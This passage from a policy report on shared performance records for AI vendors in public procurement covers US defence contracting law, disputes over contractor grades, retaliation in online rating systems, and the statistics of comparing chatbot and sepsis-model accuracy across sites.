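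The mistake may have come from a section number. Section 867 of the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the bill that the Armed Services Committee reported in July, was "Reform of contractor performance information requirements". In the enacted law, section 867 covers the Defense Industrial Base Fund, which supports defence manufacturing. The Association of American Universities' *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note* and Miller & Chevalier's *Key Provisions for Government Contractors in the 2026 NDAA* (2025) both describe it that way. The Senate bill had put its changes to that fund in section 849A.

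The proposal could have moved to another section, but lawyers who reviewed the Act would hardly have overlooked the end of contractor grades. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* discusses the Act's provisions on past performance and contract terminations, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier has a section on past performance, but neither mentions a system of negative events. Field (2025), in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*, notes that negotiators dropped some of the more ambitious acquisition reforms in the earlier drafts, though she may have meant other reforms.

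The Defense Department's contracting rules of March 2026 kept the five grades, but this is weaker evidence because the proposal would have given the department until June to change them.

The Act did make two smaller changes. Section 824 required the department to issue guidance by December 2026 on when it should accept a company's commercial work as past performance and when demonstrations or tests could replace a record. According to Briefing Papers' account of the Act's explanatory statement, this is meant to help companies with little or no federal history. An AI start-up that has sold only to private customers might benefit.

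Section 874 requires an annual report to the defence committees in Congress, for fiscal years 2027 to 2031, on every cancelled or terminated contract above the simplified acquisition threshold. The department must give a brief reason for each and separate contracts it no longer needed from those that failed on cost, schedule or performance. A shared vendor record should draw the same distinction, so that when a county ends its chatbot subscription after a budget cut, the cancellation is not counted as a failure.

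Lawmakers could revive the larger proposal. Committees reported the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and its U.S. Senate counterpart on 15 June 2026. Given the confusion over the 2026 Act, the final text will be a more reliable guide to whether the grades will change than a summary of a draft.

### A list for AI systems

The defence list would not cover most of what went wrong with the benefits chatbot. An official might call the wrong answers a defective product, but would have to justify that label each time. A list for AI should name the failures that buyers encounter, with a test for each that two people would apply in the same way. The limits below are examples, and an agency buying a medical system would want stricter ones.

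| Event | When it counts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The system is down for more than four hours | Logs |
| Disclosure | It shows someone's personal details to a person with no right to see them | The conversation, or a breach notice |
| Outdated rule | It still gives an old rule five working days after the change | Dated answers and the new rule |
| Drop in accuracy | The share of wrong answers at least doubles, in a random sample of 300 or more | The checked answers |
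| Unannounced change | The model or the vendor's instructions change without notice to the buyer | Identifiers in the logs, and the vendor's notices |
| Slow repair | A fault continues for more than 30 days after the buyer reports it | Support tickets |
| Withdrawal | The buyer switches off a function, or ends the contract early, because of poor performance | The buyer's dated decision |

The minimum sample matters because a county that checked only 50 answers would often report a drop in accuracy that had not occurred. If a chatbot's true error rate stays at 4%, a check of 50 answers will show a rate of 8% or more about 14% of the time by chance. With 300 answers, this happens about once in a thousand checks.

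In the sample entry, the old income limit counts as an outdated rule. The problem after the model change counts as three events: a drop in accuracy, an unannounced change and a slow repair (62 days). All three are worth recording, but a reader who added up events would think the vendor had failed on three occasions. The form should give all three events the same incident number.

Even a good list would miss many problems. A chatbot that gave wrong answers 10% of the time from its first day would never trigger the accuracy test, because its error rate would never double. An agency that never checks its chatbot's answers wouldn't notice if the error rate did double. Buyers can also miss a harm that nobody thought to list. For example, a chatbot's answers might all be correct while its tone discouraged eligible people from applying for food assistance, and the agency would see only a drop in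 applications.

An average can hide a failure that affects one group. About 24% of the county's questions are in Spanish. If the error rate in Spanish tripled from 4% to 12% and the rate in other languages stayed at 4%, the overall rate would rise only to about 6%, well short of double, so no event would appear. The county could apply the test to each language separately, but a random sample of 300 answers would contain only about 72 in Spanish, so it would have to check more Spanish answers.

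The list also can't show that a vendor is unusually good. If one company loaded every new rule within a day and warned its customers a month before each model change, while another did just enough to avoid all seven events, both would have an empty list. A buyer could tell them apart only from the error rates, the repair dates and a few sentences by someone who had worked with them, so the events should supplement those parts of the entry.

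## Protecting reporters from retaliation and vendors from unfair entries

A vendor may retaliate against an agency that files an unfavourable entry, and an unfair entry can harm the vendor. Protecting one side often burdens the other. For instance, if vendors get longer to contest an entry before anyone else reads it, the agency has to spend longer defending it.

### A vendor's remedies in the federal system

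A federal contractor that dislikes its evaluation can submit comments and ask for a review within the agency. The comments have some value because later buyers can read them. McGrath and Kanzawa (2020), in *Challenging Unfair CPARS Evaluations*, advise contractors to write for an official at another agency who knows nothing about the project and will not see any documents the comments cite. But that official can ignore the comments. Miller & Chevalier's *CPARS Ratings Matter! Challenge Negative Ones Before They Hurt You* (2024) describes a case in which the Court of Federal Claims let an agency rely on a contractor's grades alone, even though the narrative gave mitigating circumstances.

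The agency's reviewer may not be neutral either. PilieroMazza, a law firm that represents contractors, points out that the reviewing official is usually one level above the assessing official on the same contracting team.

If the review fails, the contractor can file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. The claim goes first to the contracting officer, who may have written the evaluation. The contractor has six years to file it. If the officer denies the claim, the contractor has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

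Disputes over performance grades can take years. In *Slsco, Ltd. v. United States* (Hadji, 2025), a construction company contested its grades for building about 46 miles of wall on the US–Mexico border in New Mexico. The Army Corps of Engineers had graded it marginal on every factor in October 2020. The company objected, and the contracting officer withdrew the evaluation, conceding that the government had broken many of its own rules. In January 2022 the Corps issued a new evaluation covering two years of work, with one unsatisfactory grade, three marginal and one satisfactory. The company filed a claim that September, and six months later the contracting officer raised two of the low grades to satisfactory but left quality and management at marginal. The company sued in March 2024, and the court dismissed the case in June 2025.

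Agencies can use construction evaluations for six years, so this one was still in use when the court ruled. The Corps terminated the contract in May 2021, so under the three-year limit for chatbot evaluations, it would have expired more than a year before the ruling.

The company's complaint about lateness failed because the company could not show that the delay had harmed it. The court treats missed deadlines as minor violations, and a contractor must show that it would have had a substantial chance of a better result if the deadline had been met. The company argued only that it might have improved its work or challenged the grades sooner. The court also held that the government had no contractual duty to give the company a performance report, "fair or otherwise", because the contract did not refer to the rules on evaluations.

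To successfully challenge a grade itself, a contractor must show that the official abused their discretion, which roughly means that the grade had no reasonable basis. The company complained that the evaluation did not discuss the quality of the barrier it had built, but Judge Hadji found no rule requiring an evaluation to cover how well the contractor achieved the contract's main purpose. The company also did not deny some of the specific criticisms, including that it had proposed designs that broke the contract's requirements and that some drainage gates were welded shut.

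This reasoning would worry a chatbot's buyer as much as its vendor. An official could presumably grade the vendor marginal for missing paperwork, without addressing whether the chatbot's answers were right, and have the grade upheld. The forty-first agency would then read the low grade and learn nothing from it about the chatbot's accuracy.

### What judges can order

Even when a contractor wins, Miller & Chevalier explain, the board cannot order the agency to revise a rating. It can nullify the evaluation, point out its errors and send it back with instructions to follow the rules. In a 2024 case, the Army Corps of Engineers had filed evaluations of a Romanian branch's work under its Greek parent company. The board ruled that this broke the rules and told the Corps to issue new evaluations. An AI vendor record could easily contain the same kind of error when a deployment involves a reseller,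 a vendor and a model supplier.

Correction can also come too late. Another contractor waited more than five years to file its claim. The agency agreed to change every unsatisfactory grade to satisfactory, then said this was "no longer practical" because CPARS had automatically archived the evaluations.

Damages are even harder to win. In June 2025 the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals ruled against Sungwoo, a construction contractor that had asked it to reverse unsatisfactory grades and award damages for the work lost when the agency declined to extend its contract. The board found "overwhelming record evidence" that the company had performed badly. It confirmed that it can hear claims for money when grades are arbitrary. But according to PilieroMazza's account, a contractor generally cannot recover the profits it would have made on future contracts, which for most vendors would be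 the main loss.

A contractor also usually cannot wait until it loses a competition to dispute an old evaluation, because a challenge to an award is the wrong place to do so. It can challenge how the agency used its record, but may still gain little. Pillsbury's *Consistently Inconsistent* reports a July 2025 ruling that the Navy's system for rating past performance was arbitrary, but the judge refused to grant an injunction.

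These cases concern grades that officials refused to change. McGrath and Kanzawa wrote in 2020 that the parties often negotiate ratings as part of a settlement, which is one reason judges had decided so few cases on the merits. A negotiated grade may suit both sides, but it misleads the next buyer. If the county agrees to delete its report of wrong answers in return for a $10,000 refund, it recovers money while other agencies lose information they need to judge the vendor.

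### Faster remedies and what they cost

PilieroMazza proposes several changes to CPARS. An independent reviewer would replace the reviewing official one level above the evaluator. Evaluators would have to cite contract clauses and dated documents for every criticism. Contractors would have 30 days instead of 14 to respond before an evaluation is published. A disputed evaluation would stay hidden for up to 30 or 45 days while the parties tried to resolve the dispute. After that, the agency would publish it with a flag.

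The hold would do the most damage to an AI record. A disputed entry could stay hidden for 75 days, and a vendor that releases a version every two months would have replaced the product by then. The hold would also hide only unfavourable entries, since vendors don't dispute favourable ones. Suppose 31 agencies report on the chatbot, 21 favourably and ten describing serious faults. If the vendor disputed all ten, buyers would see only the 21 favourable entries during the hold.

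It would be better to publish the measurements and dates at once, with the vendor's reply, and hold back only the disputed judgements. The sample entry could show that wrong answers rose from 4% to 12% after the model change, with the cause listed as "disputed". This wouldn't protect a vendor from a county's miscount, so the operator could remove an entry within a few days if the county can't produce the answers its staff checked.

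Independent review is worth having, but it costs money. If a reviewer charged $2,000 per dispute and vendors contested four of forty entries a year, the annual cost would be $8,000. Vendors might contest far more entries if disputes were free. A small fee, refunded if the vendor wins, would discourage that without shutting out a start-up with a good case.

The loss of candour is harder to measure. An official who expects a stranger to check every sentence will leave out useful suspicions, such as a sense that the vendor's best engineers had left. The evidence rule also adds work to the entries that already take longest to write. If a critical entry costs a county $1,500 in staff time and the rule adds $500, more counties will stay silent. The rule is still good for facts that can drive away a vendor's customers, but the record should collect most of the evidence automatically.

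A deadline is the easiest fix. Forty-five days is enough to recheck 300 answers, though perhaps not to establish whether the vendor or its model supplier caused the errors. If the deadline passes without a finding, that should be noted in the entry.

The operator should also forbid the parties from bargaining over entries. A county could correct an error at any time, and the reviewer would still see the old text, but the county could not delete an accurate entry in return for money. It also should not be able to threaten a vendor with a bad entry during a price negotiation, as some officials had done to contractors, according to Hawkins's interviews. Such a threat would be less effective if the entry consisted mainly of logs and checked answers.

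### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A large enough buyer can damage a vendor's standing without evaluating its work. In early 2026, the Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, MeriTalk reported, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk. Company executives said the label could cost it billions of dollars in lost business and reputational damage, according to CGTN (2026).

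The department relied on two laws, so the challenges went to two courts. In a preliminary ruling on 26 March, a federal judge in California blocked one of the orders, saying that the Pentagon appeared to have retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The court ruled for Anthropic again in August, and Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April it refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had ample support for concluding that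 continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic's brief (2026) says that a determination dated 3 March did not reach the company until 19 March. These are one party's arguments, though some outsiders share its concern. The technology trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), calls the decision troubling and says it leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

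The full court had apparently not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The designation arose from a dispute over what the Pentagon could do with Claude, not from a performance evaluation, so it is not evidence of how often the model gave wrong answers. A shared record that listed it beside outages and data leaks would mislead a county choosing a chatbot. The record should have a separate category for contracts that ended over terms of use, politics or price, and include both sides' accounts.

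The case also shows why a vendor should hear about a damaging entry before other buyers do. In CPARS, vendors get notice and a short period to comment. Because a government can punish a vendor for reasons unrelated to its product, no single buyer, however large, should control the record or be able to add a warning without showing the evidence to an independent reviewer.

### Fear of the vendor, and eBay's ratings

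A county lacks the Pentagon's power over its vendor. The best evidence on how customers behave when sellers can retaliate comes from online markets, where researchers can see who rated whom and when.

Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared immediately. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) studied about 700,000 completed sales from this period. Sellers usually waited for the buyer to rate first. When both sides left a problematic rating, the seller had gone second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own took a median of 0.77 days, while those who left a negative rating after receiving a positive one took about three days.

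Buyers seem to have learned from this. In one US sample, only 1.4% of their ratings were problematic, while an earlier study that Bolton and colleagues cite estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of sales. Those figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a mildly disappointed buyer might still leave a positive rating, but the gap is large. Retaliation was rare, occurring in under 1.2% of the sales in which both sides left ratings. But the threat alone could keep buyers quiet, so an operator that finds no vendors punishing critics should not conclude that customers feel safe.

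Bolton and colleagues then tested two remedies on 192 students in a laboratory market. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller took the winner's money and chose what quality to deliver. One version copied eBay's open ratings. A "blind" version hid each side's rating until both had had a chance to rate. A third version kept the open ratings and added a second score, given only by the buyer, which the seller could not see before rating the buyer.

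| | Open ratings | Blind ratings | Open ratings plus a buyer-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | About 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | About 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a feedback score of 10 | About 50% | About 80% | About 80% |
| Gain in market efficiency | n/a | 16% (not statistically significant) | 27% |

Both remedies led buyers to rate mediocre goods more harshly and made a good score a better guide to quality. But the blind version reduced the number of ratings, because people could no longer leave a positive rating in the hope of getting one back. The buyer-only score did not cause this drop.

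eBay adopted the buyer-only score in 2007. It showed only averages, and only after a seller had at least ten ratings. Some buyers then used the two channels differently. Of those who gave the lowest hidden score, about 15% still left a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 46.8% of those who gave the lowest score and a negative public rating. That is strong evidence that sellers could not identify who had given the hidden scores.

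### Simultaneous reviews at Airbnb

The home-rental site Airbnb tested the blind approach in May and June 2014. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, compared hosts and guests who could see each other's reviews immediately with others who had to wait until both had written one or the time limit had passed.

Unlike in the laboratory, more people wrote reviews when reviews were hidden, partly because they were curious about what the other side had written. Holtz and Fradkin (2020), in *Tit for Tat?*, report that the rate of reviews with negative text rose by 12% among guests and 17% among hosts. Guests' one-star ratings fell by 31%, which they attribute to less retaliation. But the absolute changes were small. The share of guests' reviews with negative text rose from about 13% to 14%, and the share with five stars fell from 74% to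 73%.

Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection from the more candid reviews. Adverse selection here means that bad hosts attract bookings because guests can't tell them from good ones. Perhaps a shift of one percentage point was too small to help. Blind ratings made people more candid in both studies, but neither found that they clearly improved trading. The only clear gain came from the buyer-only score in the laboratory.

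### Hiding one customer among forty

eBay could protect its buyers because each seller had many of them and a rating was just a number. The chatbot vendor has forty customers and knows them all. An entry about a county website with 60,000 questions, 24% of them in Spanish, identifies the county as surely as its name would.

Publishing only an average doesn't always hide individual ratings. Suppose ten customers have rated the vendor's support and the average is 4.5 out of 5. An eleventh submits a rating and the average drops to 4.18. The total has gone from 45 to 46, so the new customer must have given a 1, the lowest possible score, and the vendor can guess who it was if it knows whose report was due. The operator should therefore add ratings in batches, perhaps once a quarter, and never fewer than five at a time. Batching delays the ratings, and a vendor with six customers would rarely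 have enough new ones for a batch.

Opinions about the vendor, such as whether it is honest about faults or whether the customer would buy again, could go into a pooled score like eBay's to hide who gave them. Measurements and events would stay in the named entry, because they are useless to other buyers without the details of the deployment. The vendor may resent these entries, but it has less reason to blame the official who filed them if the software opens the form automatically after an outage and every customer has to complete it.

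The operator could also use the simultaneous reveal here, by having the county and the vendor each describe the year's main problems separately and then showing each the other's account at the same time. A vendor that didn't know what the county would say would have more reason to mention the outdated income limit in its own account. Each side could reply once before other buyers saw the entry, which would keep the vendor's right to answer and add about two weeks.

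A vendor can still retaliate by answering a critic's support requests last. The repair dates in the record offer some protection. If the vendor normally fixes faults in 11 days but takes 40 for a county that has just filed a critical entry, the operator can ask why. A few repairs are weak evidence of retaliation, so the contract should also guarantee every customer a maximum repair time.

### Contracts that keep customers quiet

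Some customers cannot report because their contracts forbid it. The software company Oracle has long barred customers from publishing speed tests of its database without permission. Such terms are known as DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s embarrassed the company.

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and federal rules issued in 2020 bar developers of certified health-record systems from restricting what customers say about usability, security, data exchange, and users' experiences. Developers can still protect some intellectual property and limit discussion of parts of the software that users never see, but they cannot use those exceptions to stop a hospital from reporting a safety hazard to a government agency. Developers have reason to comply because many hospitals and doctors would not buy their products without certification.

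The benefits chatbot needs no such certificate, so its customers would have to get the same protection from their contracts. The federal rules on buying AI are a weak model because they protect only an agency's right to disclose test results "internally", so a vendor might still forbid a federal office to show its results to a county. A better clause would let any customer report its error rates, negative events and repair dates to the shared record and to regulators, despite any confidentiality terms in the contract. It could give the vendor a short time, say 30 days, to repair a security hole before the details appear.

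A county with one small contract may not get that clause, but a state that negotiates for forty agencies probably could. The clause should also cover lawsuits. A true statement of fact is not defamatory under US law, but a county can spend a lot proving that its entry was true. The state could promise to defend any agency that filed an entry in good faith and kept its evidence.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

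US aviation has dealt with a different fear, that people will be punished for mistakes they report themselves. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying. Pilots, controllers and others report dangerous situations, and NASA removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents.

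The reporter also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and they had not committed another in the previous five years. Sending the reports to NASA helps because NASA has no power to punish pilots.

Officials who buy AI have similar reasons to hide errors. An employee who forgot to upload a new policy manual, for example, will not want to explain why the chatbot misled people for weeks. A state could promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes that they report within ten days. Buyers would then see more of the failures that vendors and customers cause together, which each side now has a reason to blame on the other.

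But NASA's system would be a poor model for the whole record. It removes the names of airlines as well as pilots, so passengers can't use it to compare companies. Because reporting is voluntary, it also can't measure how common a problem is. It would work better as a model for a second channel, used for warnings. A county that feared retaliation for a named entry could confidentially tell the record's operator that its chatbot had disclosed someone's case details. The operator could then check the vendor's other deployments and, once it had found independent evidence, name the vendor in a warning to buyers.

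### Closed and public records

A closed record lowers the risk for both reporters and vendors. Officials can write more freely in CPARS than they could on a public website, and a vendor's rivals can't quote its worst evaluation in their marketing. Holtz and Fradkin describe how publicity inflated ratings on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Scores rose steadily from 2005, and by 2014 more than 80% were between 4.75 and 5 stars. Clients avoided low ratings because they felt bad about harming a freelancer's prospects. Their private feedback, which did less harm, did not follow the same pattern.

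CPARS also shows that keeping grades from the public doesn't guarantee candour. Officials there rarely give low grades, which the contractor and the agencies that award its next contracts can still see. A closed record also excludes people with good reasons to read it, including the county considering the chatbot and residents who rely on its answers.

Under the United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, a public body that signs a contract worth more than £5 million must normally set at least three performance indicators. It must then assess the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the ratings, which run from "good" to "inadequate". Public bodies must also publish a notice within 30 days, including under smaller contracts, if a breach leads to termination, damages or a settlement, or if a supplier keeps performing badly after a proper chance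 to improve.

Settling a dispute therefore doesn't keep it off the British record, which reduces the temptation to trade silence for money. But most purchases like the benefits chatbot wouldn't receive annual ratings, because five years at $600,000 a year comes to $3 million, well below the threshold. The scheme is also too new to show whether British officials will resist the pressure that pushed up ratings on Upwork.

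For an AI record, it seems best to publish checkable facts, such as the amount of use, outages, error rates with their sample sizes, and repair dates. Access to opinions and longer narratives could be limited to regulators and public buyers, including counties. The operator must tell reporters that it can't guarantee this confidentiality. Vendors already worry that freedom-of-information laws may make public anything they write to a government, and the same laws could force a county to release its own entry. Unless a legislature exempts the narratives, officials should write them assuming that the vendor, its rivals and the local newspaper may eventually read them.

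## Comparing vendors from uneven records

When a buyer compares the entries on two vendors, one will nearly always have a lower error rate. That vendor may be better, or it may have been lucky, handled easier questions, had customers who reported fewer of its errors, or since replaced the product. Any of the last four can make the worse vendor look better, and a reader can check for most of them with simple arithmetic.

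### How many answers are enough

Suppose staff check 1,000 randomly chosen answers from a chatbot and find no serious failures. With 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of finding no failures would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. In the county from the sample entry, whose residents asked 60,000 questions in a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 180 serious failures.

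This limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers checked. A county that finds no failures in 300 answers can rule out failure rates above 1%, but it would need 3,000 answers without a failure to rule out rates above 0.1%.

Comparing two vendors takes more evidence. If one chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong and a rival gets 3% wrong, the number of answers to check for each vendor is:

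(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 means that if the two vendors were equally good, the comparison would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, or the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size.

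Large differences are much easier to detect than small ones. In the sample entry, wrong answers rose from 4% to 12% after the model change, and about 180 answers from each period would have been enough to detect the increase. Buyers and regulators can therefore use a shared record to spot a very bad product quickly, but they need a lot of evidence to tell two decent ones apart.

Comparing many vendors at once produces more false differences. Twenty vendors make 190 pairs, so even if all twenty were equally good, a reader who tested every pair at the 5% level would expect to find nine or ten false differences. A league table needs a stricter test, and should show vendors as tied when that test can't distinguish them.

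### Why more deployments help more than more answers

The figure of 3,800 assumes that the answers are independent, but answers from the same deployment are related because they depend on the same policy manual, settings and public. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a within-site correlation. For a chatbot with an average error rate of 2%, a correlation of even 0.02 means that the true error rates at different sites have a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Some sites would have almost no errors, and others would have error rates of 4% or more.

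If the answers come in deployments of 500 with that correlation, the reader has to multiply the sample by 1 + (500 − 1) × 0.02, or about 11. Telling 2% from 3% then takes about 42,000 answers, or 84 deployments, for each vendor. Checking fewer answers at more sites is far more efficient:

| Answers checked at each deployment | Deployments needed per vendor | Answers checked per vendor |
|---|---|---|
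| 500 | 84 | 42,000 |
| 100 | 114 | 11,400 |
| 50 | 152 | 7,600 |

The statistical case for pooling is that a single county can't tell from its own records how unusual its site is. Checking 42,000 of its own answers would tell it a great deal about its own chatbot, but only as much about the vendor's general performance as 50 independent answers would.

The same arithmetic limits how small a difference between vendors a shared record can show. If each of the benefits vendor's forty customers checked 500 answers, and a rival's forty customers did the same, a reader could tell a 2% error rate from one of about 3.5%, but not reliably from one of 3%. These figures assume a correlation of 0.02, which the record's operator should replace with an estimate from the pool once enough reports have arrived.

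The forty-first agency wants to predict what will happen at a new site, which requires more answers than finding out which chatbot had done better at its existing sites. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on three standard tests, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider range.

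NIST recommends considering mixed models, statistical models that can estimate both how hard each question is and how able each AI system is. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the simplest kind, which gives each group of results its own deviation from the overall average. Defence testers use it to allow for good and bad days. In a vendor record the groups would be deployments, so one unusual county couldn't dominate the vendor's result. The operator should publish and test the extra assumptions the method requires about the data.

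### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Hospitals provide an example of how much one product's performance can vary between sites. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually judge such models by AUROC, the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it. A perfect model gets 1, and a coin toss gets 0.5.

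Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers who tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan got 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals.

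Later research suggests that the Michigan result was not a fluke, but also that one hospital could not have predicted its own result from another's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected eleven results for the original model from three studies. The results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, with a pooled average of 0.65, and none reached the bottom of Epic's range. Patel and colleagues attributed 99.7% of the variation to real differences between the results rather than chance. Their review does not cover every test, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results from 0.47, which is worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

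Nine of the eleven results came from a single network of hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. In Patel and colleagues' figures, the model scored 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at two where fewer than 5% had it. Nine hospitals are too few to prove the cause, but sepsis may be harder to pick out among very sick patients.

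Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
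| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which an alert catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. But the old version's results ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's lowest was 0.82. A buyer who saw only the old version's best result and the new version's worst would have concluded that the update made the model worse. Reports from a site that has used both products are therefore especially valuable. If a county switches from one benefits chatbot to another, its two entries are better evidence of how the chatbots differ than two entries from unrelated counties.

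A model's measured performance can also depend on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the model on 198,494 visits at a health system in Massachusetts. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they used. That spread is almost as wide as the one across Wong and colleagues' four health systems.

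A model's measured performance can also depend on when its input data was recorded. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a sepsis model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. Once doctors order tests or treatment, the patient's data reflects their suspicions, and the model may have been copying those suspicions. For a chatbot, readers can spot a similar problem from the entry's description of any human review.

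### When the better vendor has the worse total

The sepsis model did worse at hospitals with harder cases, and a vendor's product can likewise do worse when customers use it for harder tasks. In this invented comparison, Vendor A's customers mostly use its chatbot for easy questions, such as office hours, while Vendor B's customers mostly use its chatbot for hard ones, such as housing rules.

| | Vendor A: wrong answers | Vendor B: wrong answers |
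|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Hard questions | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 640 of 8,000 (8%) |
| All questions | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) | 656 of 10,000 (6.6%) |

Vendor B has a lower error rate on both kinds of question, but its overall rate is more than three times as high, mostly because the two vendors' customers asked different mixes of questions.

The forty-first agency can correct for this by applying both vendors' error rates to its own mix of questions. If it expects 70% easy questions and 30% hard ones, Vendor A would get 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7% wrong, and Vendor B would get 0.7 × 0.8% + 0.3 × 8%, or about 3.0%, wrong. These figures would differ for an agency with a different mix, so the record should list error rates by question type so that buyers can do the calculation themselves.

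The evidence is too weak to conclude that B is the better product. The gap on easy questions is small enough to be chance. The gap on hard questions only just passes the usual 5% significance test, and would fail it after any realistic allowance for similarity between answers from the same site. The safe conclusion is that A's much better total is no reason to prefer A.

Case mix can also distort the share of alerts that are correct. In Wong and colleagues' study, MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but only 20% of its flagged visits involved sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon. Sepsis was about three and a half times as common in Oregon, so even an alert issued at random was more likely to be correct there. If MetroHealth had Oregon's sepsis rate and its model kept the same error rates, about half of its flagged visits would involve sepsis. In practice the model would probably make more errors,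 because the patients would be sicker.

When there are more than two or three types of case, an operator can calculate how many failures to expect from each deployment's mix of cases and compare that number with the actual one. Hospitals already do this for deaths. *Development and Validation of the Hospital Medicine Safety Sepsis Initiative Mortality Model* (2024) describes a Michigan registry that adjusts sepsis death rates for how ill the patients were, because unadjusted comparisons would be unfair. For a chatbot, the expected number of errors might depend on the topic, the language and whether the question concerned one person's case.

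The adjustment works only for differences that the form records. Two counties might both tick "housing rules" even though one gets simple questions about deadlines and the other gets questions about shared custody. The categories also need fixed definitions, because a vendor that could label its own questions would have a reason to call more of them hard.

### Failures that nobody reports

Even with identical questions, vendors' totals depend on what share of failures their customers report. Suppose Vendors C and D each have 50 serious failures in a year. C's customers report 80% of them and D's customers report 20%, perhaps because D's contracts discourage complaints. The record shows 40 failures for C and 10 for D, so D looks four times as safe.

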